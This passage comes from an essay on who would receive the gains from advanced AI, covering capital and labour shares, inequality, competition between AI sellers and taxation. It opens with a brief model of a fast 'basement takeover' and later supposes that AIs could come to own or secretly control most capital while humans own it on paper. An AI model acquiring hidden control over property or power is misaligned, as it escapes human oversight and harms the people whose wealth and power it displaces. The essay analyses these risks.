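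A project that could improve its AI without running it on a large scale would have a *β* of zero, so its technology lead could grow no matter how little hardware it had. But with *λ*₁ at 0.5, the lead would take about 17 months to double. For it to double every week, *λ*₁ would have to be about 36. None of the 4,000 runs has a *λ*₁ near that, so they are not evidence for or against a basement takeover within weeks.

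## Who receives the gains if nobody takes over

Inequality may not be moderate even if nobody takes over. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson described a world of many competing producers in which most people might be unable to live on their wages.

Hanson compares the tasks in an economy to a landscape, and the tasks that machines do best to an ocean. As machines get cheaper or more capable, the water rises. Pay falls for people whose tasks it covers, but related tasks on dry land become more valuable. In the 1920s, mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have outweighed the losses. But if the water covers everything, no human tasks are left to become more valuable. He thought a few peaks might stay dry, because some rich people may still want human servants and entertainers.

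Most machines wouldn't get rich either. Investors would copy the most productive minds, perhaps trillions of times, until each copy earned just enough to pay for its body, space and electricity. The gains would go to the owners of land and machines. Hanson thought even a small share of this wealth would let people live comfortably, but that doesn't help people who own none of it.

### Why wages could become a small part of income

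In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel answered that he was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

Capital means everything productive except labour, such as tools, buildings and software. In rich countries its owners have usually received between 20 and 40% of income, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. Trammell and Patel explain this with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and hands become more valuable. Robots that can swing the hammers would end this effect, because extra hammers would no longer need human hands.

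How far the balance shifts depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If capital per worker grows by a factor of *g*, the ratio of capital income to wages changes by a factor of

*g*^(1 − 1/σ).

Suppose capital starts with a third of income and then grows a hundredfold per worker.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
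| 1 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 83% |

Most studies of the past put the elasticity below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect it to rise above 1 once machines can do nearly every job.

In a simple example, one household earns $60,000 in wages and owns nothing, while another does no work and receives $30,000 from its capital. Machines then raise their combined income tenfold, to $900,000.

| Situation | Wage household | Capital household |
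|---|---|---|
| Before | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| After, with wages still two-thirds of income | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| After, with wages at 20% | $180,000 | $720,000 |
| After, with wages at 5% | $45,000 | $855,000 |
| Wages at 5%, and the wage household owns a tenth of the capital | $130,500 | $769,500 |
| Wages at 5%, and a 20% tax on capital income goes to the wage household | $216,000 | $684,000 |

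If the economy grows tenfold but wages fall below 6.7% of income, the wage household ends up poorer than before. This can happen without anyone seizing anything or breaking a contract.

### Whether inequality would keep growing

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini Trammell and Patel could find for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

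They expect the real figure to be higher, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips or robots. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so most people can't invest in them. Private companies now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

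Differences in saving would also matter more. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests 50%. If capital earns 5% a year, the thriftier family is about 1.5 times as rich after 20 years. If capital earns 30%, it is about seven times as rich. Today, a family that has spent its fortune can rebuild it by working, but it could not if its work were worth almost nothing. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest and saved most, or to their heirs, unless governments around the world taxed capital heavily and taxed the rich at higher rates.

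The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he points out that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. Investors want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and they also need to recover what their machines lose in value. If better models make AI hardware lose 30% of its value a year, new machines have to earn more than 33% a year to be worth building. Capital can grow without limit only if new machines always earn enough to clear that threshold. Otherwise capital stops growing at some point, perhaps when its owners receive 70 or 80% of income.

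This is a good argument against the most extreme outcome, but 80% would still be a drastic change. In the household example, both households become much richer, but the capital household goes from earning half as much as the wage household to earning four times as much.

Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. If savers insist on earning 5% a year after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means a machine has to earn 10% before tax, so investors stop building machines that would earn less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. An agreement among all countries wouldn't prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of investing it. The objection is strong while people earn much of their income from work. It weakens as wages shrink, because people with almost no wages to lose could gain a great deal from the payments the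 tax funds.

Another possibility is that people will keep paying for things because a human does them, such as concerts and sport. Trammell examined this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, a person's satisfaction from an amount *K* of machine-made goods and an amount *L* of human services is

10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

The first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human services. But machines can multiply and people can't, so machine-made goods eventually become so plentiful that an extra bit is worth almost nothing. If *L* stays at 1, human services receive 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10.

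Trammell still thinks labour's share will probably fall toward zero. Land and natural beaches will stay scarce too, and governments may always want more weapons. Enjoying human services takes time, which people may prefer to spend on much better machine-made entertainment. Even if labour kept a sizeable share, a few star performers might receive most of it.

Trammell also points out that wages can be high even if they make up a small share of income. Italians earn a small part of the world's income, but more than they would if they were the only people in the world. Unless robots are better at everything by the same margin, people will have something to trade. But their pay may not cover food and rent, so this doesn't rule out Hanson's bleaker forecast.

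Scott Alexander had answered a similar forecast of permanent inequality in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He thinks voters who now tolerate rich entrepreneurs may be less generous toward immortal, unemployed plutocrats. He also imagines a government paying everyone $50,000 a year while investments grow a thousandfold annually. After a year, someone who saved half of one payment would have $25 million, much less than today's billionaires have, but hardly poverty. The example assumes that ordinary savers get the same returns as the rich, which Trammell and Patel doubt.

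### Owning capital without controlling it

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that debates about the economics of AI often depend on unstated assumptions. One is that people who own capital when the transition begins will still own and control it afterwards.

A reader of *Capital in the 22nd Century* thinks AIs will end up owning most capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AIs will understand better than human investors do. Britain's landed aristocracy is a possible precedent. It owned most of the country's capital before industrialization and could have paid for the factories, but industrialists who started with much less overtook it. If the economy doubles every month and human owners lose just 1% of their share to AIs with each doubling, they will have lost half their share in less than six years.

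This could happen only if AIs can hold property, or control it in practice while people own it on paper. Governments could try to forbid AIs from owning property, but hidden control would be harder to detect. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time after losing their dominance, so ownership may protect people's living standards better than it protects their power.

Owners can lack control even when only people are involved. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing to go public that seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Other shareholders could therefore own most of the company yet be unable to outvote the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely as they like as long as enough of them stay.

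Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that rich countries built their welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions and partly because elites needed healthy, educated workers and soldiers. If machines can replace those workers and soldiers, he expects elites to have no incentive to support payments to people who lose their jobs.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that people can have power because they can cause damage, even when nobody needs their work. The same reader replied that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government facing such threats would have good reason to want fewer free people. The reader's reply seems stronger, because a right to vote that depends on the ability to start an epidemic is not very secure, and most people would not want to live under that arrangement.

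### German factories and American AI

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, largely by giving imported machines to workers who had lacked them. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. How rich each country is relative to the others would then depend mostly on how much capital per person it started with. Oil and minerals would help only a little, because natural resources earn about 5% of world income.

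But a country can benefit from AI that it didn't invent. In an example from Forethought, Davidson describes German factories run with American AI. How much of the gain the factories keep depends on how many companies sell the AI. Suppose a factory produces goods worth $100 million a year. The best AI would raise this to $300 million and would cost $10 million a year to run.

| Sellers of AI | Highest price the leader can charge | Factory's gain | Leader's profit |
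|---|---|---|---|
| One | $200 million | None | $190 million |
| A leader, and a rival whose AI raises output to $250 million | $60 million | $140 million | $50 million |
| Two equally good sellers | $10 million | $190 million | None |

In the middle row, the rival also costs $10 million to run and sells at cost, so the factory would keep $240 million by choosing the rival. The leader can therefore charge extra only for its higher quality. A rival can move most of the gain to the buyers even if it never catches up. Open models that trail by a few months have this effect, since anyone with enough chips can run them.

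A factory that buys AI keeps the gain only if other factories can't buy it too. If a hundred factories buy the same AI, they will undercut one another and customers will benefit, as they have from most past innovations. If there is only one seller of AI, it could use its profits to buy the factories. Davidson raises the possibility that American companies could come to own most of the world's machines this way, even if the machines stayed abroad.

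Anthropic, one large seller of AI, had revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). More than half of the 500 largest American companies each spent at least $100,000 with it over a year. But even twice its half-year revenue is only about 0.03% of world output.

Much of that money goes to suppliers. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), computing cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge caused by a rise in its own value. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter.

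Investors seem to expect companies that sell AI to keep much of the gains. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic would need annual profits of $75 billion to earn 5% a year on that valuation. Those investors could be wrong, but they are clearly betting that competition won't eliminate its profits.

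Investment in AI is much more concentrated than its use. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported $109 billion of private investment in the United States in 2024, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These figures exclude government spending, which matters more in China. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64%, while the United States had only 28%. The profits and data centres may therefore end up in very few countries, even though people in many countries can already use AI.

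### What would spread the gains

Broad gains depend on several conditions, and each has some evidence in its favour.

| Condition | Evidence that it can hold | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Several competing sellers | Different companies have repeatedly taken the lead in AI models | Mergers, or a lead that rivals can't close |
| Open models | They have stayed within months of the best closed models | Developers stop releasing them, or governments ban them |
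| Trade | Poorer countries have grown faster by importing machines and know-how | Export bans, or machines that make foreign workers unnecessary |
| Broad ownership | 58% of Americans owned at least some shares in 2022 | Gains go to private companies, or people sell their shares to pay for food and rent |
| Taxation | Voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million in 2026 | Owners move their capital or stop investing |
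| States that can enforce the rules | American pressure made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy after 2010 | A company or tax haven becomes too powerful to punish |

These conditions can also conflict. Competition between sellers helps customers but leaves less profit for shareholders, so shares in AI companies are worth more when competition fails. Someone with shares in many kinds of companies would be better protected, because buyers of AI would gain what its sellers lost.

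AI companies could also give away part of their gains. OpenAI originally capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit arm, but later dropped the cap. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If the company became worth $100 trillion, that stake would be worth $5 trillion, or about $600 for each person in the world. A fund of this size would therefore not support many people, even if the company were enormously successful.

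Taxes could raise far more, but a recent vote shows how hard they are to pass. In November 2026, Californians rejected a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of the state's billionaires. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion. A Stanford study cited by CBS News estimated about $30 billion, partly because billionaires who had already left had taken about 30% of the taxable wealth with them. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, opponents outspent supporters by ten to one, and voters also banned new state taxes on financial assets. The result is weak evidence about national taxes, because moving to another state is much easier than leaving the country. The vote was close, with 52% against, so the opponents' spending may well have decided it.

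Faster growth would make capital even harder to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all returns into the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months.

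An agreement between countries could stop this if they could punish any country that broke it. Tax havens are easy to punish today because they have few people and so can't build large economies. But robot factories don't need a local workforce. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted enough of these factories could outgrow all the others combined, and would then have little to fear from their sanctions.
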